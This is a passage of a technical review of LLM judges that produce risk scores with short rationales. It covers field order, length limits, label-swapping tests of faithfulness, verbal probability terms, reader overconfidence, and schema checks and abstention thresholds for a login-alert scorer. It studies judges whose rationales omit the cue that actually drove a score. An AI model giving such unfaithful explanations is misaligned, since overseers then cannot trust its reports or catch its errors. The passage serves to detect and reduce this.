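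The nearest evidence comes from two models in the study by Feng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They share a base model, and DeepSeek trained R1 further to reason. On the hard pairs, removing the visible explanation changed V3's instability by 11.8 points and R1's by only 1.7, as expected if R1 had done its reasoning earlier. But on the easy pairs, both changed by nearly 3 points, in opposite directions. The instruction to answer directly may also have shortened R1's hidden reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the visible explanation.

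GPT-OSS-20B can reason before it answers, which might be why order made so little difference to it in the training experiment. It is also a better model than Qwen2.5-3B, which could explain the result too. For a current reasoning model, the position of a short rationale probably matters little to the score, but it may matter more if a team turns reasoning off to save money.

A hidden trace also defeats the purpose of putting the score first as a way to get a verdict that no argument has influenced.

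### Scores first by design

Some designers deliberately put the rationale last. In *AutoSec-RAN*, Mishra, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers an investigator's questions about attacks on mobile networks. An LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, compares each answer with a reference written from the full network evidence. It scores faithfulness, correctness, actionability and coverage, each from 0 to 1, and then writes a short rationale. The stated aim of this order is to keep the rationale from influencing the "calibration" of the scores.

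Putting the scores first keeps the visible rationale from influencing them, but it does not make them calibrated. They grade the quality of an answer, and no later event, such as a confirmed takeover, exists to check them against. The design also leaves the four scores able to influence one another. A judge that has just written 0.20 for faithfulness may give a lower score for correctness than it would have if it had scored correctness alone.

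The order could affect the headline result. The system's average score was 0.713 over 313 items, just above the threshold of 0.70 that Mishra and colleagues had set. If reversing the order lowered the average by 0.02, a much smaller relative shift than GPT-4 showed on dialogues, the system would fall below the threshold with the same answers. Two judges from the Qwen family also scored the answers, but with the same prompt structure, so their agreement with Gemma does not rule out an order effect common to all three.

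### When software changes the order

A developer can specify one order for the rationale and score and get another. Castillo found, for example, that Google's library for Gemini sorted fields alphabetically. The output was valid and contained every field, so no format check would have detected the change.

In the login record, such sorting would also move the risk level to the end. The judge would generate a probability, then a rationale for it, and then a level based partly on that rationale. If the rationale overstated the danger, it could raise the level without changing the probability.

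Field names whose alphabetical order matches the schema's order can protect against this. A text field called "evidence" sorts before "level" and "probability", and one called "rationale" sorts after them. Such names do no harm if the software preserves the schema's order, and they keep the fields in the same order if a different library sorts them.

Castillo's finding describes one library in 2024, and providers change such behaviour between versions, so a team has to check the raw responses from the software it runs. The raw text shows the order in which the model wrote the fields. The stored record may show a different order, because JSON treats an object's fields as unordered and a parser or database may rearrange them.

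The prompt and the schema can also specify different orders. If the prompt puts the rationale first but the grammar requires the score first, the mask blocks the rationale's field name until the score is complete. The judge then has to give a number where the prompt called for an explanation. Using the same order in the prompt, the schema and any worked examples avoids this.

### What a length limit does

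If the rationale comes after the score, a 30-word limit can reduce what the analyst learns, but it cannot limit the reasoning behind the score. If the rationale comes first and the judge has no hidden reasoning trace, the limit can also affect the score. Thirty words are enough to list three warning signs but rarely enough to weigh them against an innocent explanation, so the judge may read back a one-sided list just before it chooses a probability.

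None of the experiments above varied only the limit, so they cannot show how many words a judge needs. Zhang and colleagues changed the request for a "brief" justification and the order together. Lee and colleagues found a correlation between changes in length and changed answers, but it does not answer the question either.

The effect of the limit also depends on whether it is set in the prompt or enforced during decoding. A limit in the prompt lets the judge plan a short sentence, but the judge may overrun it, and Verma found that overlong text fields were a common reason for rejected records. A limit enforced during decoding can cut the rationale off mid-sentence. Suppose the judge is writing "New country and new device after four failed passwords, but the employee's travel booking matches." If the decoder closes the field after "passwords", the rationale contains only the warning signs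 and omits the booking, which would have lowered the score. The judge then chooses a probability after reading that incomplete rationale, though it may still take the booking into account because the alert mentions it.

A team can measure this on its own labelled alerts by running the same judge with rationale limits of, say, 30, 100 and 300 words in each order and the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the limit affects the score through the rationale, the Brier score should change when the rationale comes first and stay about the same when it comes last. A similar change in both orders would suggest that the wording of the limit in the prompt is the cause, since a rationale written after the score cannot affect it.

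## Whether short rationales give the real reasons, and how readers take them

A rationale can be plausible and factually correct without being the reason for the score. Suppose the login alert also mentions that the account belongs to a contractor. The judge returns 0.80, with its original rationale about the new country, the unrecognised device and the failed passwords. Somebody then deletes "contractor" and reruns the judge. The probability falls to 0.40, but the rationale stays the same.

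That rationale leaves out a word that accounted for half of the score. An analyst who compared the record with the alert would find nothing wrong, because every fact in the rationale appears in the alert and is a sensible cause for concern. A faithful rationale names what determined the score, and testing for this requires changing the input and checking how the output changes.

Putting the rationale before the score does not rule out the problem. The word "contractor" could lead the judge to write a more alarming rationale, which then raises the score. The rationale would be part of the cause but would not show that the word had influenced it.

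### Changing the label and keeping the text

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested LLM judges for this failure. Each judge read a document and two summaries of it, then returned a verdict (the first is better, the second is better, or a tie) and an explanation of two to four sentences. Labels described the summaries as the work of an LLM or of an older program that copies sentences from the document. The researchers changed the labels while keeping the texts the same, under five conditions:

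- Hidden: the judge saw no labels.
- True: the labels named the real sources.
- Flipped: the two labels changed places.
- Placebo: the summaries carried credible-looking badges with no useful information.
- Revealed: the judge decided with flipped labels, then saw the true ones and could revise its verdict.

The test used five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, run at temperature 0, and a new set of 1,000 summaries on subjects from business to mathematics.

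In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same LLM. Otherwise, a real difference in quality would have hidden the effect of a label, since the judges preferred LLM summaries to the older programs' summaries at least 97% of the time. Two people compared 100 of the paraphrased pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The "true" labels in these tests were not entirely true, however, because one of the LLM's paraphrases still carried the older program's label.

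With a plain prompt and no labels, the judges split their verdicts fairly evenly and never returned a tie. When one summary carried the LLM label, three of the five judges chose it every time. Meaningless badges also had a large effect, with four judges favouring the first summary in 68% to 100% of verdicts and Qwen2.5 7B favouring the second in 77%.

The results for the other two conditions are harder to interpret. Tapwal and colleagues describe the plain prompt's results with flipped labels as showing negligible label-following in one place and strong label-following in another. They also report that judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when the true labels replaced the flipped ones. But Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B had chosen the first summary every time under both sets of labels, so label-following cannot easily explain their changes. The request to reconsider may be the main reason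 their answers changed.

Labels could also change an explanation when the verdict stayed the same. The researchers measured this by converting each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and checking whether it was closer to a description of the label the condition favoured or of the other label. About 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's matched the favoured label. For the other three judges, the figure was at most about 10%.

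The results for a second measure, how much the explanations changed overall, are less credible. The measure is (1 − cosine)/2, using the cosine between the embeddings of two explanations, so 0 means no change and 1 means the embeddings point in opposite directions. The reported values of 0.75 to 0.81 would require cosines of −0.50 to −0.62. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries are unlikely to differ that much, and other tests in the study gave values of 0.08 to 0.28. The larger values may be on a different scale.

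Changes in style affected explanations more than verdicts. When the researchers padded one summary with repetition, verdicts in its favour rose by 4 to 11 percentage points under the plain prompt, but 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding, such as praise for detail. Making a summary more assertive had a similar effect on verdicts, and 48% to 67% of explanations matched the assertive tone.

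### Scoring by criteria and fixing the evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues tested two remedies. One prompt told the judge to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The other, Proof-Before-Preference, fixed the evidence in three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, without giving a verdict.
2. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes, which it can no longer edit.
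3. It combines the scores into a verdict and justifies it from the same notes.

The table shows how many of 1,000 verdicts favoured the first summary, with no labels and then with the LLM label on that summary.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Set criteria | Evidence fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 → 1,000 | 97 → 680 | 34 → 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 → 860 | 110 → 660 | 37 → 42 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 → 1,000 | 206 → 920 | 93 → 90 |
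| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 → 750 | 168 → 867 | 58 → 68 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 → 1,000 | 142 → 805 | 50 → 51 |

Fixing the evidence first almost eliminated the effect of the label. It also lowered the rate of revision after the true labels appeared, to between 5% and 22%. With the evidence fixed, padding or assertive language changed at most 2% of verdicts.

Four of the five judges ended up favouring the labelled summary less often with set criteria than under the plain prompt, although the researchers conclude that criteria made label-following worse. They measure label-following by the increase in the share of verdicts for the labelled summary, which they report as 0.29 to 0.51 under the plain prompt and 0.55 to 0.71 with criteria. Two of these increases do not match the published counts, so the table shows the counts. The comparison is also unfair to the criteria because the starting shares differed.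 Under the plain prompt, about half of the verdicts already favoured the first summary, so the share could rise by only about 0.5. With criteria, most verdicts started as ties, which left more room for an increase.

The criteria prompt may also have been a weak version of the remedy. The published template lists the criteria but puts the verdict before the explanation and has no field for notes or scores, so the judges may have read the criteria without working through them.

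The success of Proof-Before-Preference also needs qualifying, because the judges returned ties in 82% to 94% of cases, with or without labels. That was reasonable here, since people also called nearly all of the pairs ties. But a judge that always returned a tie would score well on resistance to labels, as it would on the stability that Feng and colleagues measured. Tapwal and colleagues do not report how well judges using this method identify the better summary when the two differ in quality. The study covers only small models and one task, and gives no confidence intervals.

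For a login alert, the equivalent would be to list the relevant facts and then score the alert from them without changing the list. If the scoring step receives only the list, the word "contractor" can't affect the score directly, but it could still influence which facts the judge lists.

### What resistance to labels shows about faithfulness

Tapwal and colleagues call a judge cue-invariant if irrelevant information changes neither its verdict nor its explanation. In symbols:

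P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

Here X is the evidence, C is the irrelevant cue, r is the verdict and e is the explanation. φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches a label, and E is the average of φ. The researchers call invariance a necessary but not sufficient condition for reliable explanations.

Passing this test is not sufficient to show that a rationale gives the real reason for a score. Suppose a judge gives every login from a new country a high score and always cites failed passwords. Adding or removing the word "contractor" would not change its output, so it would pass, even though the new country caused the high score.

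A judge can also fail the test and still give a faithful rationale. If it wrote "Risk raised because the account belongs to a contractor", the rationale would state the real cause, even if it were a poor reason. The clearest sign of an unfaithful rationale is a cue that changes the score but is missing from the rationale. An unchanged score shows only that the cues tested had no measurable effect.

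The paper's formal definition of a faithful explanation has a different weakness. It requires P(r | X, e) = P(r | X), meaning that the explanation must not change the probability of the verdict once the evidence is known. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same evidence, even a nonsensical explanation meets this requirement. If the verdict varies between runs, an explanation that matches the verdict violates the requirement, because it reveals which verdict the judge gave. The experiments avoid this problem by testing invariance instead.

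### Evidence for one side only

A rationale can name real reasons for a score and still omit every reason against it. Jang and colleagues saw this in models' reasoning about intensive-care patients. The models tended to settle on death or survival and cite only evidence for that outcome, even though a patient's record can contain signs of both.

They do not report how often this happened, but they tested whether it mattered by adding one instruction: "Weigh the evidence for survival and for in-hospital death, then decide." The risk score was the share of ten responses that predicted death.

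| Model and prompt | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, standard | 0.760 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss-120b, two-sided | 0.755 | 0.205 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3-14B, standard | 0.693 | 0.583 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3-14B, two-sided | 0.708 | 0.575 | 0.507 |

The one-sentence instruction reduced gpt-oss-120b's Brier score by about 12%, which is a useful gain. It made little difference for Qwen3-14B, whose Brier score was still about twice what answering 0.5 every time would give. Jang and colleagues conclude that one-sided reasoning is a systematic limitation. The results fit that conclusion, but the instruction may instead have made the models more cautious in general without making their reasoning more balanced.

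Training on one-sided rationales did more visible harm. On another set of intensive-care records, a small model trained to give only an answer had an AUROC of 0.864. Training it on rationales that supported only the true outcome lowered this to 0.838, even after averaging ten responses per patient. Training it on a separate rationale for each outcome gave 0.869, which is too close to 0.864 to show that these rationales improved the ranking, but they did provide an explanation without lowering the AUROC.

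Jang and colleagues also tested whether their trained model's rationales were faithful. For 1,000 patients, they picked sentences from the rationale for the predicted outcome, erased the measurements those sentences cited, and ran the model again. Erasing the same number of measurements at random, as a control, hardly changed the predictions. The predictions changed more as more of the cited measurements were erased, and with all of them gone, agreement with the original predictions was below chance.

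This is good evidence that the cited measurements affected the score, but measurements missing from the rationale could also have affected it. We would also expect the drop below chance if all the evidence for one outcome were removed and the evidence for the other were kept. In the contractor example, erasing the failed passwords might well lower the score, and the rationale would then pass this test despite leaving out a major cause.

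The rationales also changed when the researchers erased half of the cited evidence. Another model rated each original sentence from 1 (retained in the new rationale) to 5 (absent). Sentences that had lost their evidence averaged 4.63, and the others averaged 1.86. Only 1.3% of the model's rationales cited a feature or value that was missing from the patient's record. These results come from a model trained to write two-sided rationales, so they don't show how an ordinary judge behaves with a 30-word field.

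### Right verdict, wrong reason

A judge can also choose correctly but give a reason unrelated to why the choice was correct. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when the right reason is known. The study paired correct answers to 2,092 questions with answers that each contained one planted error. The error was an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overstated claim or a missing condition, such as a medical exception.

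Seven judges wrote a rationale of two to four sentences and then chose the better answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the seven, checked whether the rationales for correct choices identified the planted error. It accepted 622 of 700 rationales (88.9%). A human reviewer examined the 78 rejected rationales and judged that 10 had identified the error. By that count, 68 of the 700 correct choices (9.7%) had a rationale that missed the error.

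The judges differed much more on the hard cases, the 245 questions that at least one judge had answered wrongly. The share of correct verdicts with an acceptable rationale ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the 95% confidence intervals run from 11% to 78% for Gemini and from 75% to 100% for Claude. The results are consistent with samples of only nine rationales for Gemini and twelve for Claude, so the ranking of the judges is very uncertain.

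Scoring rationales only for correct verdicts can also make a weak judge look better than it is. GPT-4o mini gave acceptable rationales for 75.0% of its correct verdicts on the hard questions, but few of its verdicts were correct. Li and colleagues estimate that it got both the verdict and the rationale right on only 20.3% of the questions, compared with 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The human check largely supports the automatic one. The reviewer agreed with Sonnet 4.6 on 110 of 120 rationales and thought Sonnet had been too strict on the other ten. Six of those ten concerned missing conditions, where it is harder to tell whether a rationale has identified the problem. There was only one reviewer, who could see Sonnet's decisions, which probably raised agreement.

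This test measures whether a rationale is correct, not whether it is faithful. A judge might prefer an answer for its confident tone, then notice the planted error while writing the rationale. It would pass by giving a reason that did not cause its choice. Another judge might accurately report that it chose an answer for its clarity, and it would fail. For a login record, the same check could show that the rationale mentions the decisive fact, but not that the fact produced the 0.80.

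### When the words and the number disagree

The rationale and the probability can also express different levels of risk. A judge might return 0.80 with the rationale "Account takeover is possible", which suggests a much lower risk, or 0.10 with "Takeover is likely".

People disagree about what words like "likely" mean. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects human estimates from earlier studies. In a 1967 study, "likely" meant a probability of 0.72 on average, while in a 1982 study the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. Two analysts who read "likely" in the same rationale could therefore reasonably differ by 30 percentage points in the risk they infer.

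Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven probability terms, ten times each. The models put the terms in the same order as people do, and nearly all agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other terms higher numbers than people do. The difference was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and about 37 for people. People also disagree most about "possible", so even the human average poorly predicts how one reader will interpret it.

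A model can also be inconsistent when it converts between numbers and words. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word or phrase, and then asked in a separate request what number that phrase meant. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 6.0 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15.0. GPT-5.4 nano and Mistral 7B were off by about 27 points, which is worse than the average error of 25 from always answering 50.

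Those requests tested terms in isolation. In a scoring record, the judge chooses its words with its number already in context, which may help keep the two consistent. Verma found no mismatch between words and numbers when the words were set categories, but the risk is probably greater in a free-text rationale, where no rule fixes which words go with which numbers.

Petridis and colleagues also asked for the number and a short reason in one JSON record. This usually made a model's numbers more consistent across repeated requests, but it did not bring them closer to human ones. It also produced some strange failures. GPT-5.4 nano once gave "impossible" a 90% chance after reversing the scale. gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how likely someone was to type the exact text of the prompt. The number and reason agreed, so a check for consistency within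 the record would have passed this answer even though both were about the wrong event.

Choosing a phrase from a closed list does not solve the problem either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models 100 probability estimates for an event, such as a flood or a patient having cancer. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for the event's likelihood and one of seven for the certainty of the prediction. Decoding enforced these lists, and nearly every output was valid.

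Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the models from 0 to 1 on whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, with a penalty for phrases a model never used. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, Qwen3-32B scored 0.78 and most of the others did much worse. GPT-5.4's phrases were also close to ranges set by experts, with an average error of 0.08. The models chose phrases no better when they were given the most probable value directly than when they had to work it out from 100 estimates. The researchers conclude that the difficulty is in putting a known number into words.

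On certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. By the study's formula, choosing at random among four of the seven phrases would score about the same. Part of this poor result comes from the test's design. Models lost marks for never using the phrase "completely uncertain", but there was good reason to avoid it, because the standard deviation of the estimates was only about 7 percentage points even in the most uncertain cases. When the researchers compared the phrases with the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

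The two studies also suggest that readers could err in opposite directions. If models attach higher numbers to words than people do, a reader will tend to infer a lower risk than the model's estimate. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues instead found that models used phrases that overstated the likelihood. The studies tested mostly different models, and one had them turn words into numbers while the other had them turn numbers into words. A model may not be consistent between the two tasks, so an analyst can't apply a standard correction to the words in a rationale. When the number and the words conflict, a team can at least check the number against outcomes.

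### What readers do with an explanation

Readers may trust a score more because it comes with an explanation, whether or not the explanation makes the score more reliable. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice and short-answer questions. They compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, and measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

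People who read the model's default explanations overestimated how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A 30-word limit on the rationale may therefore help readers, because it leaves less room for persuasive detail. But even a rationale as short as "Clear account takeover" expresses more certainty than most long explanations.

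Explanations can also help people find errors. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared people who checked factual claims with no help, with retrieved passages, with an explanation from a language model, with arguments on both sides, or with both passages and an explanation. The study concluded that language models help people verify claims except when the models are convincingly wrong.

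The people in that study were poor at recognising their own mistakes. Those who received help rated their confidence above 0.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong. People who read only an explanation, or arguments on both sides, were less confident than those who read retrieved passages, whether they were right or wrong. Showing both sides seems to have made people more cautious in general, which is useful, but it does not seem to have helped them see which of their judgements were wrong.

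Jang and colleagues came closer to risk scoring when they asked clinicians to rate their model's rationales. The clinicians rated two-sided rationales 0.62 points more helpful than one-sided ones and saw no difference in correctness. These ratings do not show whether the rationales helped clinicians make better decisions about patients.

The experiments on trust used questions and factual claims, not scoring records. They varied the explanation, so they cannot show whether a precise number such as 0.85 raises trust by itself. The results are a reason to expect that analysts who read risk records will be overconfident, but they can't be used to estimate by how much.

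Whether a persuasive rationale does harm depends on how often the judge is right. Let a be the share of the judge's verdicts that are right, f the share of right verdicts that the analyst wrongly overrules, and c the share of wrong verdicts that the analyst catches. The share of correct final decisions is:

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Suppose that, without a rationale, an analyst overrules 10% of the right verdicts and catches 50% of the wrong ones. A persuasive rationale makes the analyst more trusting, so these figures fall to 2.5% and 20%. With these invented numbers, the results are:

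| Judge's own accuracy | Final accuracy without the rationale | Final accuracy with the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| 80% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 60% | 74.0% | 66.5% |

The analyst accepts more of the judge's verdicts in every row. Accepting more helps when the judge is very accurate, makes no difference in the middle row, and does considerable harm when the judge is often wrong. A satisfied analyst would need to know the outcomes to tell these cases apart.

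An unfaithful rationale is especially likely to lower c. In the contractor example, the analyst could check all three stated facts, find them true and accept the score, because the record doesn't show which word doubled it. A rationale that mentioned the contractor status would look less professional, but it would make the mistake easy to spot.

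## How to design and test a scoring record so that unsupported scores show

The login record used so far has no fields for missing evidence or for the parts of the alert the judge relied on. A designer can add these fields, and ordinary code can check some of them before an analyst sees the score.

### The login record, rebuilt

Suppose the alert reaches the judge as five lines of text, and the lookup of the employee's travel bookings has failed:

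```
time: 03:12
login country: new to this account
device: not recognised
failed passwords before login: 4
travel bookings: lookup failed
```

A redesigned record for this alert could look like this:

```
{
  "evidence": {
    "country_history": "present",
    "device_history": "present",
    "failed_passwords": "present",
    "travel_bookings": "missing"
  },
  "quotes": [
    "login country: new to this account",
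    "device: not recognised",
    "failed passwords before login: 4"
  ],
  "rationale": "New country, unrecognised device and four failed passwords. Travel bookings unavailable.",
  "risk_level": "high",
  "probability": 0.70
}
```

The schema puts the evidence first, so the judge lists the facts before it scores them, as in the method Tapwal and colleagues tested. The schema also permits "unclear" for each evidence item, "insufficient_evidence" for the risk level, and null for the probability.

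| Change | Failure it addresses | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| List of evidence | A score that hides missing data | Data that is present but wrong, such as another employee's history |
| Quotations that code matches against the alert | Fabricated facts | A real quotation that is irrelevant, or that leaves out contrary evidence |
| An escape value in every closed list | A forced choice of level | A judge that guesses anyway |
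| A probability that can be null | An invented number, such as 0.50 | A number based on weak evidence |
| Rules that link the fields | Contradictions, such as "low" with 0.95 | A consistent record that is wrong throughout |

Code should fill in the list of evidence wherever it can. The monitoring software has a record that the bookings lookup failed, but a judge might mark the bookings as present.

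Code can then apply rules like these to the finished record:

- The probability is null if, and only if, the level is "insufficient_evidence".
- If the country and device histories are both missing, the level must be "insufficient_evidence".
- A record with a score needs at least one quotation, and every quotation must match the alert.
- "Low" goes with probabilities below 0.20, "medium" with 0.20 to 0.59, and "high" with 0.60 or more.

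The second rule is probably the most useful, because many of the models in PhantomFill did not use their escape values. Under this rule, the code withholds the score even if the judge guesses. The team has to decide in advance which evidence is essential. Requiring every item would send too many alerts to analysts, and a high score without the travel bookings is defensible as long as the analyst can see that they are missing.

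A record that breaks a rule should go to a person. If the pipeline instead tells the judge that its score needs a quotation, the judge may pick any line that fits and keep the score.

### What a matched quotation proves

The strictest check is whether each quotation appears in the alert character for character. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also accepted quotations that differed only in capitals, symbols or formatting, and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. Ellipses are risky in a short alert because a quotation such as "Device: … recognised" can use only the alert's words but reverse their meaning. A minimum length is also sensible, since a quotation such as "4" would match far too much.

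Another option is to number the lines of the alert and have the judge return line numbers from a closed list. Code then copies the text of those lines, so the judge cannot misquote it, though it can still choose an irrelevant line.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a real quotation supports the claim beside it. Fourteen models answered 222 synthetic medical questions from four clinical guidelines and were told to attach a quotation to every claim. Code checked whether the quotations were real, and an LLM judge decided whether they supported every part of the claim. The percentages below are shares of all claims each model made.

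| Model | Has a real quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | After a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Checking only whether quotations are real would give the first three models similar scores, although GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported about twice as many claims. Most of Claude Opus 5's quotations that didn't fully support a claim supported part of it. For the last column, the researchers searched the guideline sections the model had read for quotations that would support the whole claim. They usually found some, so the model had mostly quoted too little rather than made the claims up. A failed support check is therefore a reason to review the rationale, but it doesn't prove that the rationale is false.

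A quotation can be real without supporting the claim, so it helps to record separately whether it is real and whether it supports the claim. The judge in *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination in longer conversations, has one field for whether the reference is sound and another for whether its content supports the claim.

In a risk record, quotations can support the facts in the rationale but not the probability. For example, a login alert doesn't include the fact that 70% of similar logins are takeovers.

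It is unclear how much quoted evidence improves the scores. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), judges worked through a fixed checklist and cited evidence from the text, and code then checked that evidence. On student essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders rose from 0.44 with a plain prompt to 0.71 with this method, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more.

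But their method also fits the scores to 200 human-graded examples, and the methods they compared it with in the main test had no such step. All four judge models started between 0.20 and 0.48 and ended between 0.68 and 0.72, so the checklist and the fitted step may account for much of the gain. Hong and colleagues report that the fitted step alone does not explain it. Even so, the rise of 0.27 is the effect of the whole method, and there is no reason to expect the same rise from adding only a quotation field.

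*ProofPatch* (2026) tested whether machine-checked evidence helps a judge decide if mathematical statements written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, match their informal originals. Adding the evidence to the prompt left accuracy about the same (84.0%, compared with 84.5% without it), because the judge already caught most of the errors that the evidence revealed. Letting the evidence override the judge changed seven verdicts and improved five of them. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but they are consistent with the argument for applying rules in code rather than only describing them to the judge.

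### Checking meaning after format

*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each sentence of a hospital discharge summary with the patient's records and returns a verdict, the reasoning and an evidence grade. The grades are E1 (strong support), E2 (indirect support), E3 (no support) and E4 (contradiction).

The system has three layers of checks. A schema sets the fields and their types, further software steers and repairs the JSON, and code then applies four rules about meaning:

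1. If the verdict is that the sentence is a hallucination, the grade must be E3 or E4.
2. If the grade is E3, the reasoning must explain why the sentence is a problem although nothing contradicts it.
3. If the grade is E4, the reasoning must cite the record that contradicts the sentence.
4. If the verdict is that the sentence is not a hallucination, the grade must be E1 or E2.

If a record breaks a rule, the system retries up to three times. If the last result still breaks a rule, the system keeps it and logs the problem. Ye and colleagues chose this design so that no result would disappear, but in a risk queue this design would let a contradictory score through unless somebody read the log.

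The rules can't detect a record that is consistent but wrong. One summary mentioned an intravenous infusion for dehydration, and the system graded it E3 because the procedure records did not list one, but the discharge instructions implied that the patient had received it. The verdict, the grade and the explanation all agreed, so the record passed.

Ye and colleagues tested the system on 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, in which another LLM agent had planted errors. Training on similar errors raised the share of contradictions that a 14-billion-parameter model caught from 43.0% to 90.9%, and 76.5% of the trained model's alarms were right. Validation raised the share of outputs with usable JSON from 70–80% to nearly 100%. The published comparisons vary the training data and the way the system organises patient records, but none removes the four rules, so the rules' contribution is unknown.

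Invented facts remained very hard to catch because there is no record to check them against. The trained model's F1 score for them was only 0.111 out of 1. Its score for every error type was below its overall score of 0.823, so part of the problem may be that it also had to name the type of error.

This weakness matters for a further test, in which the system checked 25 summaries written by Meditron-7B, a medical language model. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%) and labelled 38 of those 45 as invented facts, the type of error it was worst at. No clinician checked the flags, and Ye and colleagues rightly call the 29% a screening estimate.

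### Withholding scores to limit errors

A record can pass every check and still have the wrong verdict. One way to limit such errors is to accept only the verdicts the judge is surest of and send the rest to a person. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, show how to choose the confidence cut-off with a statistical guarantee.

Their judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, and each verdict has an uncertainty score U. They calculate U from the token probability p of "True":

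U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

U is highest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Their prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, which avoids the near-certain token probabilities that tend to follow written reasoning. The system accepts a verdict if U is at most a threshold t. The error rate among accepted verdicts, and the guarantee for it, are:

R(t) = P(verdict is wrong | U ≤ t)

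P(R(t) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

α is the highest error rate the team will tolerate, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails because the labelled cases happened to be unrepresentative. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the team can be 95% confident that at most 10% of accepted verdicts are wrong.

To set the threshold, the team runs the judge on cases with known outcomes and counts the errors among those it would accept. It then calculates the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the highest true error rate that would still produce so few errors at least 5% of the time. Suppose a team has 400 investigated alerts and considers three thresholds:

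| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Middle | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| Loose | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 12.2% |

All three observed error rates are below 10%, but the loose threshold fails because its true error rate could plausibly be 12.2%. The middle threshold seems best.

Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one will look safe by luck. The proof by Badshah and colleagues covers thresholds fixed in advance, but their main procedure searches through many. They offer a stricter version that divides δ by the number of combinations tried. With three thresholds, this raises the middle bound to about 10.6%, so it no longer passes. A simpler remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled alerts and calculate the bound on another.

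Low error limits need many labelled cases. Even if the judge makes no errors on them, the team needs 59 accepted cases to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%, and 299 for 1%.

Badshah and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 questions from each of four sets, using four judges with up to 14 billion parameters. The average error rate stayed within the limit for every combination of judge and question set, but the share of verdicts accepted varied widely. With a 10% limit, the method accepted 63% of Qwen3-8B's verdicts on one set of trivia questions and only 4% on a harder set.

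When the judge was too uncertain, the system searched the web, asked it again and applied a second threshold to the new verdict. With a 20% limit, this raised the share that Qwen3-8B could accept on one set from 7% to 82%. For a login alert, the equivalent would be to retry the failed bookings lookup before sending the alert to an analyst.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the labels. In the main results, another LLM decided whether each answer matched the reference. On one set, with a 15% limit, the judge could accept 56% of verdicts under those labels but none when the labels required an exact match.

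An overall error limit can also be nearly useless when the event is rare. If 2% of alerts are takeovers, a judge that always answers "no takeover" is wrong only 2% of the time, so it can meet a 5% limit while missing every takeover. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example for the MAPIE Python library, sets separate limits for positive and negative verdicts and has the judge abstain when its score falls between two thresholds. Separate limits would control false alarms, but the judge that always answers "no takeover" would still meet a 5% limit on negative verdicts, because 98% of them would be right.

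The team therefore also needs to limit the share of takeovers that the system accepts as harmless. To support a 5% limit, the team would need to investigate at least 59 takeovers and find that the system missed none of them. At a 2% takeover rate, finding 59 would take about 2,950 random investigations.

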